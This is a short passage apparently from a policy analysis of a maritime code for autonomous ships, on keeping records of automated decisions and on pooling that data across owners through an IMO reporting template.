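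Some of this data will exist anyway. Under the code, ships should store enough detail to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions, for at least 30 days, and provide it to the flag state on request. Thirty days cover only about two passages, so owners would have to keep the data much longer to estimate how often rare events happen. They would also have to combine their data with other owners', since most companies will have only a few such ships at first. IMO's planned reporting template could make that possible if it includes the time and cause of every request for help, whether each link was working, how long the reply took, and what the ship did in the meantime.
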